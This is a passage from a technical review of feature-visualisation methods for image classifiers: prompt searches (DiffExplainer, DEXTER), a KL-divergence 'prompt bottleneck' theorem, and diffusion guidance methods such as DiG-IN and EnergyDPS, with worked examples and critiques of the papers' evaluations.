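Pennisi and colleagues found similar cues in CaffeNet, an older classifier. Their images for "bee" showed flowers, those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees, and those for "flagpole" showed the US flag. Nguyen and colleagues' earlier generator-based method had produced images of bees for the "bee" class. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older generator could only produce images like its training data, so its images could fail to show what the classifier relies on.

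That is plausible, but a search that returns flowers does not prove that flowers activate the "bee" output more than bees do. The search might have stopped at a prompt that was good but not the best. Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the random starting point and that the search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear images.

### Searching for real words

A soft prompt does not give a reader a description of the unit. Pennisi and colleagues therefore tried a variant that had to choose a word from the vocabulary, and for the "bee" output of the noise-resistant ResNet-50 it produced "a picture of flower cluster". DEXTER develops this idea into a full method. It chooses the words with BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks in sentences. Carnemolla and colleagues illustrate the process in their presentation slides with the "bee" class:

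1. The software takes the template "a picture of a ___" and puts an adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of it. The search changes only this vector.
2. BERT processes the vector and the template, and gives each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary a score for the blank.
3. The software picks one token, such as "flower", using these scores and some random noise.
4. A conversion table finds the same token in CLIP's vocabulary, which has 49,408 tokens.
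5. The image generator Stable Diffusion makes an image from "a picture of a flower".
6. The classifier processes the image, and the gradient passes back through all these steps to the adjustable vector.

A longer template has six blanks, in the form "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", and so on.

The conversion table limits each blank to words or fragments that BERT's and CLIP's vocabularies both store as a single token. If a BERT token has no match in CLIP's vocabulary, the table replaces it with zeros, which produce a meaningless prompt, so the search learns to avoid that token.

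Picking a word would normally block the gradient, so DEXTER uses a standard workaround, the Gumbel-softmax. If token $j$ has score $l_j$, the software adds a random number $g_j$ to it and picks the token with the highest total. It also computes a smooth version of this choice:

$$o_j = \frac{e^{(l_j+g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(l_k+g_k)/\tau}}$$

The random numbers come from a distribution chosen so that the tokens' scores determine how often each one wins. If "flower" scores 2, "honey" scores 1 and all other tokens score far lower, "flower" wins about 73% of the time. The generator receives only the winning word, while the gradient passes back through the smooth values $o_j$. This gradient is approximate because the generator never makes an image from a mixture of the two words. The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely the smooth version resembles a single choice, and DEXTER sets it to 1.

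### The losses that steer DEXTER

The main loss depends on whether the target is a hidden unit, which Carnemolla and colleagues call a feature neuron, or a class output. If $n$ is the target's value for the generated image, the loss is

$$\ell(n) = \begin{cases} -n & \text{for a feature neuron} \\ -\log n & \text{for a class neuron} \end{cases}$$

For a class, $n$ is a probability. Doubling it lowers the loss by $\log 2$, about 0.69, whether it rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8, so the loss strongly rewards improvement even when the classifier gives the class a very low probability. A hidden unit's activation is not a probability and may have no upper limit, so DEXTER maximizes the activation directly.

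In early experiments with this loss alone, the gradient that reached the adjustable vector was so small that the search was slow or failed. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that rewards BERT for predicting the best word found so far.

In the example from their slides, the target word for the blank is at first a random one, "human". BERT then picks "flower", and the classifier gives the resulting image a higher probability of being a bee than any earlier word achieved. "Flower" becomes the new target, and the auxiliary loss pushes BERT to predict it again. The gradient of this loss has a short path, because it does not pass through the generator or the classifier. With several blanks and several target units, the total loss is

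$$L = \sum_k \ell(n_k) - \sum_i \log q_i(y_i)$$

where $q_i(y_i)$ is the probability that BERT gives to the current target word $y_i$ for blank $i$.

A word might do well once by luck, so the software compares words by their average loss over every time BERT has picked them. A word can still do well by luck the first time it is picked, because its average then comes from a single image. In one search for the "patio" class, the target word started as "head" and changed to "tree", "house" and "terrace" before reaching "patio".

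DEXTER depends heavily on this auxiliary loss. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images from each final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. Adding the auxiliary loss raised the average from 24 to 44 for prompts with one blank and from 12 to 75 for prompts with several. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from trying words and keeping track of the good ones, and less from the gradient that passes through the generator.

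### From images to a written explanation

DEXTER then turns its images into text. For a bias report, it collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to the target class. ChatGPT-4o mini, a language model that accepts images, describes each one in a sentence. A second copy of the model receives the class name and the captions, describes the features the captions share, and judges whether the class is biased. The process needs only the classifier, so a researcher can use it when the training data is secret.

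The second copy doesn't receive the images, so it can't report a detail that the captions leave out. Because it has the class name, it may also fill in details it associates with that class.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the written reports on FairFaces, a dataset of face photographs. They trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59, one on a balanced set and the other on a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group. A hundred crowd workers, who knew which classifier was biased, rated how accurately the reports described the presence or absence of the bias. The average rating was 4.01 out of 5.

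The reports' wording is less impressive than the rating. For the younger class of the biased classifier, the language model listed possible biases in skin tone and facial features before it mentioned gender, then wrote only that a "slight focus" on men could suggest a bias. The experimenters had deliberately introduced only the gender bias. A reader who did not know this might have looked first for a problem with skin tone.

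Carnemolla and colleagues also compared these reports with reports that the same language model wrote from captions of the training photographs. The average similarity in meaning, measured automatically, was 0.90, where 1 means identical. But all the reports follow the same template and discuss the same kind of subject, so two reports on different classifiers might also score well.

### Tests on class outputs

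The main test of DEXTER's prompts used 30 ImageNet classes and the noise-resistant ResNet-50. Carnemolla and colleagues chose the classes from Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people have labeled the five hidden features that matter most to each class as core, if they respond to the object itself, or spurious, if they respond to something that merely appears with it. All five features were core in 15 of the classes and spurious in the other 15. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100, that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

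| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43 | 86 | 65 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 | 60 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33 | 48 | 40 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 | 75 |

For classes with core features, DEXTER barely beat a prompt containing only the class name. Its advantage was in classes with spurious features, where a picture of the object often fails to activate the output and some other cue works better. Turning DiffExplainer's soft prompts into captions discards much of what its search found, so its low score is not a fair measure of the method.

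Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether the cues in the written reports affect the classifier. They extracted phrases from each report and added them to a prompt with the class name. The average rose from 65 images to 81. Twenty classes improved, seven stayed the same and three got worse. The largest drop was for "rifle", where people in dark clothing were an unhelpful cue.

Some of these gains are better evidence about the classifier than others. "A picture of a space bar" activated the right class 6 times in 100, and adding "grid layouts with framed artworks" raised this to 57. Framed pictures have little to do with keyboards, so the classifier probably responds to the grid. For "puck", the number rose from 0 to 79 when the prompt also mentioned ice hockey. The classifier might rely on players and ice, but it might only be that Stable Diffusion didn't draw the right kind of puck until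 the prompt mentioned hockey.

DEXTER's words also helped improve classifiers. The Waterbirds dataset mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well by using the background and then fail on a landbird over water. DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the landbird class, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to find training images that matched the wrong class's words better than their own class's. They then trained a new classifier with a method that focuses on the group with the most errors.

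Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with few men in its "blonde" class, it rose from 47.7% to 91.3%. Similar training with the true group labels achieved 89.9% and 90.0%, respectively. DEXTER needs no photographs to find its words, but using them this way requires the training images and their class labels. The words were good enough for this task but didn't fully describe the classifier. For "blonde", they were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", none of which refers to hair.

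DiffExplainer's own test with a known bias was simpler. Pennisi and colleagues trained an age classifier on faces in which each of six age ranges contained only one ethnicity. The generated images clearly showed the ethnicity paired with each age range, along with some signs of age. The test shows that the method can find a strong bias when the experimenters know to look for it, but it doesn't measure how often the method would find a subtle one.

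### Why class outputs suit prompt search

A class output has a name before the search begins. The classifier learned to associate the output with photographs that people labelled with that name, and image generators learn from pictures whose captions use many of the same names. There is therefore often a short prompt that activates the output. For the classes with core features, the class name alone was enough 86% of the time.

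The name also lets researchers check the result, and DiffExplainer's automatic test for spurious features depends on it. For each feature, software searches ten generated images for the named object and measures how much of each image the object covers. If the average falls below a threshold, the system labels the feature spurious. The test can't be run on a hidden unit that has no name, because there is no object to look for.

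Most hidden units have neither advantage. A short phrase may not describe what they respond to, and there is no label for checking whether the search found only part of it. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompt methods can therefore succeed on class outputs and still fail on internal features. They later tested DiffExplainer on features of DINOv3.

### Tests on internal units

Both papers test hidden features, but the measured results come from the five most important features per class in Salient ImageNet. These features are in the penultimate layer of the noise-resistant ResNet-50, just before the class outputs, and were included because they help predict a named class. They are probably among the easiest hidden units to connect with words. Carnemolla and colleagues also show examples from three other classifiers, using the five features with the largest weights for each class.

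Pennisi and colleagues tested DiffExplainer on 90 classes, with 15 for each possible number of spurious features from none to five. They did not maximise the hidden feature alone. For feature activation $s$ and class $k$, the search minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p_k(G(z,c)) - s(G(z,c))\big]$$

The class term was added because a feature often contributes to several classes, so an image made for the feature alone might show an object from another class, and the test for spurious features would then go wrong. But this term is a proxy objective, and like the "cat" score for the cat-and-car unit, it can hide part of what the feature responds to.

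The results fit this concern. In classes where all five features were core or all five were spurious, DiffExplainer's labels agreed with the human ones more than 80% of the time for living things, and agreement was also high for inanimate objects. A method could do well on these classes by judging the class as a whole, since all five features have the same label. In the other 60 classes, which contained both kinds of feature, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected from coin flips.

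Pennisi and colleagues blame the human labels, which relied on heatmaps that often highlight several things. They may be right about some labels, but the labels for the other classes came from the same procedure. If the labels are unreliable, the high agreement on those classes is also weaker evidence.

A study with 100 computer science graduate students compared DiffExplainer with feature attack, a method that edits an image to increase a feature's activation. Participants saw photographs with the important regions highlighted and rated how closely each method's images resembled those regions. DiffExplainer averaged 3.08 out of 5 and feature attack averaged 2.40. The difference was statistically significant, but 3.08 is close to the middle of the scale.

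Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on hidden features using the same 30 classes as in their prompt comparison and single-blank prompts, which had worked much less well than longer ones on class outputs. A hundred crowd workers compared the generated images with highlighted regions of photographs and chose the kind of similarity they saw, if any. They chose meaning or context more often for DEXTER's images, and shape, colour or texture more often for DiffExplainer's. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER's. The overall difference was significant ($p = 0.032$).

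One would expect this split from the two search spaces. DEXTER has to use a word, which usually makes the generator draw a recognisable thing. DiffExplainer can adjust its embedding freely, and Carnemolla and colleagues note that its images are often abstract patterns. They treat this as a weakness, but a pattern might be the more faithful picture of a unit that detects a texture.

Neither study tested whether people could predict how strongly a unit would respond to a new photograph, the test on which optimised images had done worse than ordinary ones. Carnemolla and colleagues give no figures for how strongly DEXTER's images activate the hidden features. They use CLIP to score image quality by whether a picture is closer to "Good photo." or "Bad photo." DEXTER scores 0.94 and DiffExplainer 0.89, but a good picture of the wrong thing could score just as highly. The instructions published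 with their code cover only searches for a class output.

### Dependence on the generator

Both teams acknowledge that the generator may produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. DEXTER discards them with Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, so it can't properly explain a unit that responds to such content. The other limitation that Carnemolla and colleagues state is that DEXTER is slow. Optimisation takes about ten minutes per class on modern hardware, while the final images and report take about 15 seconds. At that rate, explaining an SAE with 50,000 features one at a time would take nearly a year.

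Both methods depend on the image generator, but neither team lists what it cannot draw as a limitation. DiffExplainer's generator has a much wider range than the older one that Pennisi and colleagues criticise, but it has the same kind of limit. If it draws an object badly or never draws it from a certain angle, the search can't discover that a unit responds to that object or angle.

The generator also adds things that are not in the prompt. A prompt containing "harbor" will probably produce an image with water, boats and sky, so a strong response from the waterbird output does not show which of these the classifier uses.

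Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether a misleading start could distort DEXTER's results. They began the search with a wrong word, such as "lion" for the "tiger" class, and found that the final prompts worked as well as before, with an average of 77 images in 100 compared with 75. The search can evidently recover from a bad first word. But both conditions used Stable Diffusion, so the experiment could not detect a bias in the images it generates. A researcher could test for such a bias by repeating the search with a different generator or by checking the proposed explanation on real photographs.

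## The prompt bottleneck theorem: what a search over prompts cannot reach

A better generator or better wording can improve a prompt search, but the search can still return only what some prompt makes the generator draw. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues stated this restriction as a theorem, which they call the prompt information bottleneck, and proved it in a few lines. How much the theorem reveals about real prompt searches is less clear, because it shows that the restriction causes a loss but not how large the loss is.

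### An explanation as a distribution of images

Zhou and colleagues treat an explanation as a probability distribution over images instead of a single picture. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images, and $q(x)$ its probability in the explanation. Faithfulness requires the average activation $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ to be at least a target $m$, and interpretability requires $q$ to stay as close to $p$ as that target allows.

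The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is how many times as probable an image is in the explanation as in nature, and the KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the explanation's images. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence is infinite if the explanation includes images that have zero probability in nature, but it stays finite if the explanation only leaves out a common kind of image.

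Suppose there are only four kinds of image, all equally common: cats, cars, dogs and houses. A unit has activation 1 on cats and cars and 0 on dogs and houses, and the target is $m = 0.9$. Cats and cars must then make up at least 90% of the explanation. Since all four kinds are equally common, the explanation closest to natural images splits 90% equally between cats and cars and the remaining 10% equally between dogs and houses. This distribution, $(0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05)$, has a divergence of 0.368 nats from natural images.

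A researcher could instead require every image's activation to exceed some threshold, as when choosing top-activating examples from a dataset. Zhou and colleagues object that when strong activations are rare, most of the images that pass are just above the threshold, so changing the threshold slightly can replace much of the gallery. They compared the two rules in a toy world of points on a plane, each with a score between 0 and 8. When both rules gave an average score of 6, the probability of any event differed from its natural probability by at most 0.42 under the threshold rule and 0.31 under the average rule. But the average rule also lets in images that don't activate the unit at all. In the four-image example, one picture in ten shows a dog or a house.

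### The best unrestricted answer

For any set of images, calculus gives the distribution that reaches the target with the smallest divergence. Attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the activation target and another, $\lambda$, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and look for the minimum of

$$\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - \beta\Big(\sum_x q(x)s(x) - m\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_x q(x) - 1\Big)$$

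At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ is zero:

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \beta s(x) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $q(x)$ gives the tilted distribution:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's natural probability by $e^\beta$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger $\beta$ gives a higher average activation, so the researcher raises $\beta$ until the average reaches $m$. If natural images already average $m$ or more, $\beta$ is 0 and $q^*$ is $p$. In the four-image example, $e^\beta = 9$, so each cat or car is nine times as probable as each dog or house.

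The formula is much older than its use in interpretability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on aligning language models, traces it to work by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) had already described activation maximisation as sampling from a model of natural images multiplied by a classifier's probability for a class. That product is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$ and $s(x)$ equal to the logarithm of the class probability. Nguyen and colleagues used the same framework in their survey to compare older methods. Zhou and colleagues add an account of what a search loses when it can't reach this distribution.

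The tilted distribution is the best answer to the stated problem, but it can still make one of a unit's meanings easy to miss. Suppose a unit has activation 9 on cars and 8 on cats, and the two are equally common. At a target mean activation of 8.9, $q^*$ contains nine cars for every cat. If the activations were equal but cats were a hundred times as common as cars, it would contain a hundred cats for every car. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: favouring natural images may miss unnatural ones that matter to the model. Some departures from $q^*$ would therefore be improvements for a researcher who wants to list everything a unit responds to.

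### The cost of a restricted search

The theorem follows from splitting one logarithm in two. For any distribution $q$ with a finite divergence from $p$,

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \log\frac{q(x)}{q^*(x)} + \log\frac{q^*(x)}{p(x)}$$

By the definition of $q^*$, the last term equals $\beta s(x) - \log Z$. Averaging over the images in $q$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z$$

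For $q^*$ itself, the average activation is $m$ and the divergence from $q^*$ is zero, so $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p) = \beta m - \log Z$. Subtracting this from the previous line leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*) + \beta\,(\mathbb{E}_q[s] - m)$$

The last term is the cost of overshooting the target. It can't be negative for a distribution that reaches $m$, so every such distribution satisfies

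$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) \ge \mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$$

This also confirms that $q^*$ is the best answer, because $\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$ is positive for every other distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same result from a general identity, using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. When $q$ meets the target exactly, the result resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with divergences in place of squared distances.

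To apply the inequality to prompts, let $Q$ be the set of all distributions that a generator can produce from a single prompt, and let $p$ be what the same generator produces without one. If $q^*$ is not in $Q$, any prompt that reaches the target produces a distribution $q$ with an extra divergence of $\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$. The smallest possible extra divergence depends on how close such a prompt can bring $q$ to $q^*$.

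The table applies this to the four-image example. The extra divergence is the divergence from natural images minus the best answer's divergence, 0.368 nats.

| Explanation | Cats | Cars | Dogs | Houses | Average activation | Divergence from natural images | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0 |
| "Cat" prompt | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.799 | 0.431 |
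| "Cat" prompt that draws only cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.386 | 1.018 |
| Slightly uneven mixture | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.374 | 0.006 |

The first "cat" prompt activates the unit exactly as much as the tilted distribution does, so comparing activations would not reveal that anything is missing. In 20 images from this prompt, a person would see about 17 cats, one car, one dog and one house. They would probably conclude that the unit detects cats and that the car is as irrelevant as the dog.

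### Several prompts, and features that have none

Suppose a researcher adds a "car" prompt that produces $(0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05)$. Taking half the images from the "cat" prompt and half from the "car" prompt gives $(0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05)$, which is exactly the tilted distribution, so the extra penalty disappears. Several prompts can therefore fix the explanation of a polysemantic unit if each of its meanings has a prompt. A single prompt such as "a cat or a car" could do the same if the generator drew a cat half the time and a car the other half.

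The researcher still has to find the second prompt. Suppose the only choices are the "cat" prompt and the "car" prompt, each with a divergence of 0.799 nats. A search for the best single prompt will return one of them, and its score won't show that the other would have done equally well.

Combining prompts doesn't help with a feature that none of them expresses. For example, each of InceptionV1's curve detectors responds to curves at one orientation. Suppose the word "curve" makes a generator draw eight orientations equally often, and a detector has activation 1 on one of them and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is $1/8$. If "arc" and "bend" give the same average, so does any mixture of the three prompts. A mixture's average can't exceed that of its best component, so no mixture of these prompts can reach a target of 0.9.

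A similar problem can arise even when a prompt activates the unit strongly. If every prompt that produces a certain mesh texture also makes the generator draw a fence, every mixture of those prompts will contain fences. It will then be hard to tell whether the unit responds to the texture or the fence.

*DiG-IN* (2023) made a practical version of this argument before the theorem appeared. It guides a diffusion model directly with a classifier or one of the classifier's neurons, partly because text guidance is often too imprecise. The paper also points out that finding a prompt that captures what the researcher is looking for can be as hard as the original problem.

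Whether a prompt can express a feature also depends on the kind of prompt. A soft prompt can use the embedding of any real token as well as all the values in between. A soft prompt can therefore produce everything that a hard prompt of the same length can, so the lowest possible extra loss is no higher for soft prompts than for hard ones. A soft prompt might also produce the right curve when no phrase does. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts mainly steer concepts that people can describe in language. This objection applies more strongly to DEXTER's hard prompts than to DiffExplainer's soft ones.

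### What the theorem leaves open

The proof doesn't depend on using prompts. The inequality would still hold if the set $Q$ contained the outputs of a generator that draws only faces, or images with a fixed mix of frequencies. The theorem therefore can't show that prompts are a worse restriction than any other.

A restricted search can also easily miss $q^*$. The tilted distribution keeps the natural proportions of everything that doesn't affect the unit, including backgrounds, camera angles and weather. Hardly any prompt will match all of these, so nearly every prompt falls somewhat short of $q^*$, for simple units as well as complicated ones. The slightly uneven mixture in the table also misses $q^*$, but it shows both meanings clearly and falls short by only 0.006 nats.

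A larger divergence also doesn't always mean a worse explanation. Suppose half of all natural images of each kind have studio lighting, which doesn't affect the unit. A prompt that produced cats, cars, dogs and houses in the ideal proportions, but always with studio lighting, would add $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, to the divergence. That is more than the 0.431 nats from hiding the cars, even though the studio pictures would give a reader a much better idea of what the unit detects.

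Zhou and colleagues did not measure the extra KL divergence for a real prompt method. They computed KL divergences only in a toy setting of points on a plane, comparing top-activating examples, regularised optimisation and their own sampler. Even there, they first had to blur each method's samples into a smooth distribution, because a finite set of points has no finite KL divergence from a continuous distribution.

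The theorem can explain why prompt methods might succeed on class outputs but fail on internal features only if the tilted distribution is close to the distribution some prompt produces for most class outputs, and far from any that a prompt can produce for many internal features. This assumption is plausible, but it depends on the particular generator and features, so only experiments can test it.

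The search in the theorem also differs from the searches that researchers run. The theorem compares $q^*$ with the prompt that has the lowest KL divergence among those that reach the target. Pennisi et al. and Carnemolla et al. instead try to maximize the activation, with no KL term.

In the four-image example, such a search would rank the prompt that produces only cats (average activation 1) above one that produced the tilted distribution (average activation 0.9). These searches could therefore miss a good prompt even if one existed for the generator.

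The inequality still applies to whatever prompt a search returns. If $m$ is the average activation that the prompt achieves, the overshoot term is zero and the excess is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$. But part of that excess may come from the search's choice of prompt rather than from a limit on what prompts can express.

People often fail to find a prompt for an image even when a suitable one exists. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) generated 554 images with ten text-to-image models and gave each person five attempts to reproduce an image with the model that had made it. Other people rated 60% of the reproductions as unsatisfactory. They judged the fifth attempt closer to the original than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

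Vafa and colleagues had generated every original image from a caption, so the failures don't show that no prompt could produce the images. Participants did not know the random noise used to generate each original, but letting them choose the noise made no significant difference.

If an automatic search returns images that barely activate a unit, there may be no suitable prompt, or the search may have missed one, just as a person writing prompts by hand might. A researcher could start to separate these possibilities by testing the search on units for which a good prompt is already known. If it often failed on those, its failures on other units would be weak evidence about the limits of language.

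### Adding another goal

A proxy objective can also move the search away from the tilted distribution, even when the search has access to every possible image. Zhou and colleagues call one version of this task injection. It means adding a score $f(x)$ from outside the unit, such as the probability of a class or a CLIP match to some text, and requiring its average to reach a level $r$. With both requirements, the distribution closest to natural images has the form

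$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x) + \eta f(x)}$$

where $\eta$ is the weight of the new score. If $q^*$ already reaches $r$, then $\eta$ is 0 and the explanation doesn't change. Otherwise it has to move away from $q^*$. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the average activation stays at $m$, the divergence from $q^*$ is at least

$$\sup_{\eta \ge 0}\big\{\eta r - \log \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[e^{\eta f}]\big\}$$

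At $\eta = 0$, the expression in braces is 0 and its slope is $r - \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[f]$. If $r$ is higher than the average of $f$ under $q^*$, the slope is positive, so a small increase in $\eta$ makes the bound positive.

In the four-image example, let $f$ be a "cat" score that is 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. The tilted distribution $q^*$ gives an average score of 0.45, so requiring an average of up to 0.45 adds no divergence. If the requirement is 0.85 and the average activation stays at 0.9, the closest distribution to $q^*$ is $(0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)$, which is what the "cat" prompt produced. Its divergence from $q^*$ is 0.431 nats, while the general bound guarantees at least 0.346. The extra requirement reduces the car image's probability from 0.45 to 0.05 without lowering the unit's average activation.

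A proxy can also replace the activation altogether. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which studies how to train a model on an imperfect stand-in for its real goal, gives an exact formula for this kind of loss. If the score of a distribution $q$ is its average activation minus $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)/\beta$, the tilted distribution $q^*$ has the highest score, and any other $q$ scores exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)/\beta$ less.

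Suppose the researcher keeps $e^\beta = 9$ but replaces the activation with the "cat" score. The best distribution for that proxy is 75% cats, with one-twelfth each of cars, dogs and houses. The unit's average activation falls from 0.9 to 0.83, and the overall score falls from 0.732 to 0.583. Cars are now no more common than dogs, because both have the same proxy score.

Zhou and colleagues attribute task injection to both DiffExplainer and DEXTER, but this is too broad. When the target is a hidden feature, Pennisi and colleagues add a class score to DiffExplainer only in their test for spurious features, and Carnemolla and colleagues don't add one to DEXTER at all. DEXTER's auxiliary loss favours words whose images activate the target, so it isn't an outside goal either. When the target is a class output, the class score is what the researcher wants to explain, so it isn't an outside goal.

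Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS, their method for guiding a diffusion model without a prompt, to show how an outside goal can change an explanation. They guided the diffusion model with the activation of one SAE feature in the vision model DINOv3 and a CLIP score for a detailed description of a great white shark swimming underwater. They then compared four images that activated the feature about equally but had very different CLIP scores.

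| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| CLIP score | 4.2 | 10.1 | 31.3 | 40.8 |

The content of the images changed greatly as the CLIP score rose, although the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. The problem extends beyond language. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the CLIP score with a measure of how closely each pixel matched a chosen reference image, the results increasingly resembled that image, again at similar activations.

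These examples don't show how often an outside goal causes a serious problem in practice. Zhou and colleagues also accept that such a goal is appropriate when a researcher wants to explain behaviour on a particular task, for example by finding which irrelevant cues raise a class's score.

It is also unclear why the images with high CLIP scores still activated the feature. They may contain something the feature normally responds to, which the other images show in a different form. Or the guidance may have added a small pattern that activates the feature but has little to do with the visible subject. Covering different parts of each image and measuring the activation again would help distinguish these possibilities.

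## Searching over images directly: energy-guided diffusion on DINOv3

A diffusion model builds an image over many denoising steps, and a researcher can steer each step without a prompt. The software estimates how strongly the unfinished image will activate the unit, computes which small change would raise that activation, and makes the change before the next step. The search can therefore reach a curve at one exact angle, or a texture that has no name, even if no prompt would produce it.

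*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) used this idea to study the human visual cortex. Its method, BrainDiVE, steers a diffusion model with gradients from a network that predicts brain activity. For well-studied brain regions, the generated images showed the kinds of things those regions were known to prefer. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used BrainDiVE with a different predictor, and the images again matched the known preferences. Researchers studying features inside an artificial network rarely have known preferences to compare the images against.

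### DiG-IN: searching over the generator's inputs

The search space in *DiG-IN* lies between prompts and images. It uses Stable Diffusion with a denoising procedure that adds no new randomness along the way, so the generator's inputs completely determine the image. For $T$ denoising steps, the search adjusts three sets of variables:

- the starting noise $z_T$
- a separate text conditioning $C_t$ for each step, which starts as the text encoder's output for an ordinary prompt
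- a separate null text $\varnothing_t$ for each step, which starts as the encoder's output for an empty prompt

The null text matters because Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. Changing either input therefore changes the picture. For a neuron with activation $s$, the search looks for

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} \; s\big(D(z_0(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t)))\big)$$

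where $z_0$ is the finished compressed image and $D$ expands it into pixels.

DiffExplainer finds one soft prompt that has to work at every step and with any starting noise. DiG-IN can use a different conditioning at each step and fits everything to one image, so its final values need not correspond to any prompt, hard or soft. Words still influence where the search starts, because a model that accepts images first lists the objects in the five training photographs that most activate the neuron. Stable Diffusion then generates eight images of each object, and the search begins from the object whose images have the highest average activation.

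DiG-IN applied the search to the last layer before the class outputs of an ImageNet classifier. Four neurons in this layer each responded to a different kind of water. Each neuron's average activation was between 12.66 and 18.21 on the images made for it, and at most 2.67 on the images made for any of the other three.

A simple prompt did not capture these preferences. For one of the neurons, "water" was the best listed object name, but two Stable Diffusion images generated from that prompt activated it at only 0.02 and 2.12. Two training photographs reached 7.95 and 7.24, and two DiG-IN images reached 17.61 and 16.42. This is good evidence that a single noun can miss what a hidden unit detects. It doesn't show that language can't describe what the unit detects, because the team tried only object names in a fixed template, and a fuller description of the right kind of water might have worked.

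DiG-IN can also edit a real photograph to raise or lower a neuron's activation, while a penalty discourages changes to the main object. One neuron in another classifier contributed to the class "fiddler crab", but human labellers had judged that it responded to something other than the crab. Editing photographs to lower its activation removed the sand from the background. In six published examples, the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.86–0.99 to 0–0.34.

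These edits connect the neuron to the classifier's behaviour, which a gallery of sandy pictures could not do. But the edits may also have changed other parts of the background, and six chosen examples don't show how often the effect occurs.

DiG-IN shows one concept for each neuron and does not try to list everything that activates it. If the search for the cat-and-car unit started from the word "car", its images would probably all show cars.

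### How EnergyDPS works

EnergyDPS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses a diffusion model that was trained on ImageNet photographs and takes no text prompt. The aim is to sample images from the tilted distribution, which is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$.

The method adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a technique for tasks such as restoring a damaged photograph. DPS steers each denoising step towards images that fit the damaged one, and EnergyDPS steers towards images that activate the unit. Starting from pure noise $x_N$, it repeats four operations for each step $i$, from $N$ down to 1:

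1. The denoising network processes the noisy image $x_i$ and outputs $u_i$, the direction in which the image would become more probable. The software uses this to estimate the finished, clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}\big(x_i + (1-\bar\alpha_i)\,u_i\big)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_i$ is close to 0 when the image is almost all noise and close to 1 when it is almost clean.

2. The vision model under study processes the estimate $\hat{x}_0$, which gives the activation $s(\hat{x}_0)$.
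3. The software takes an ordinary denoising step. This mixes $x_i$ with $\hat{x}_0$ and adds a little fresh noise, which produces $x'_{i-1}$.
4. It then nudges the result in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$$

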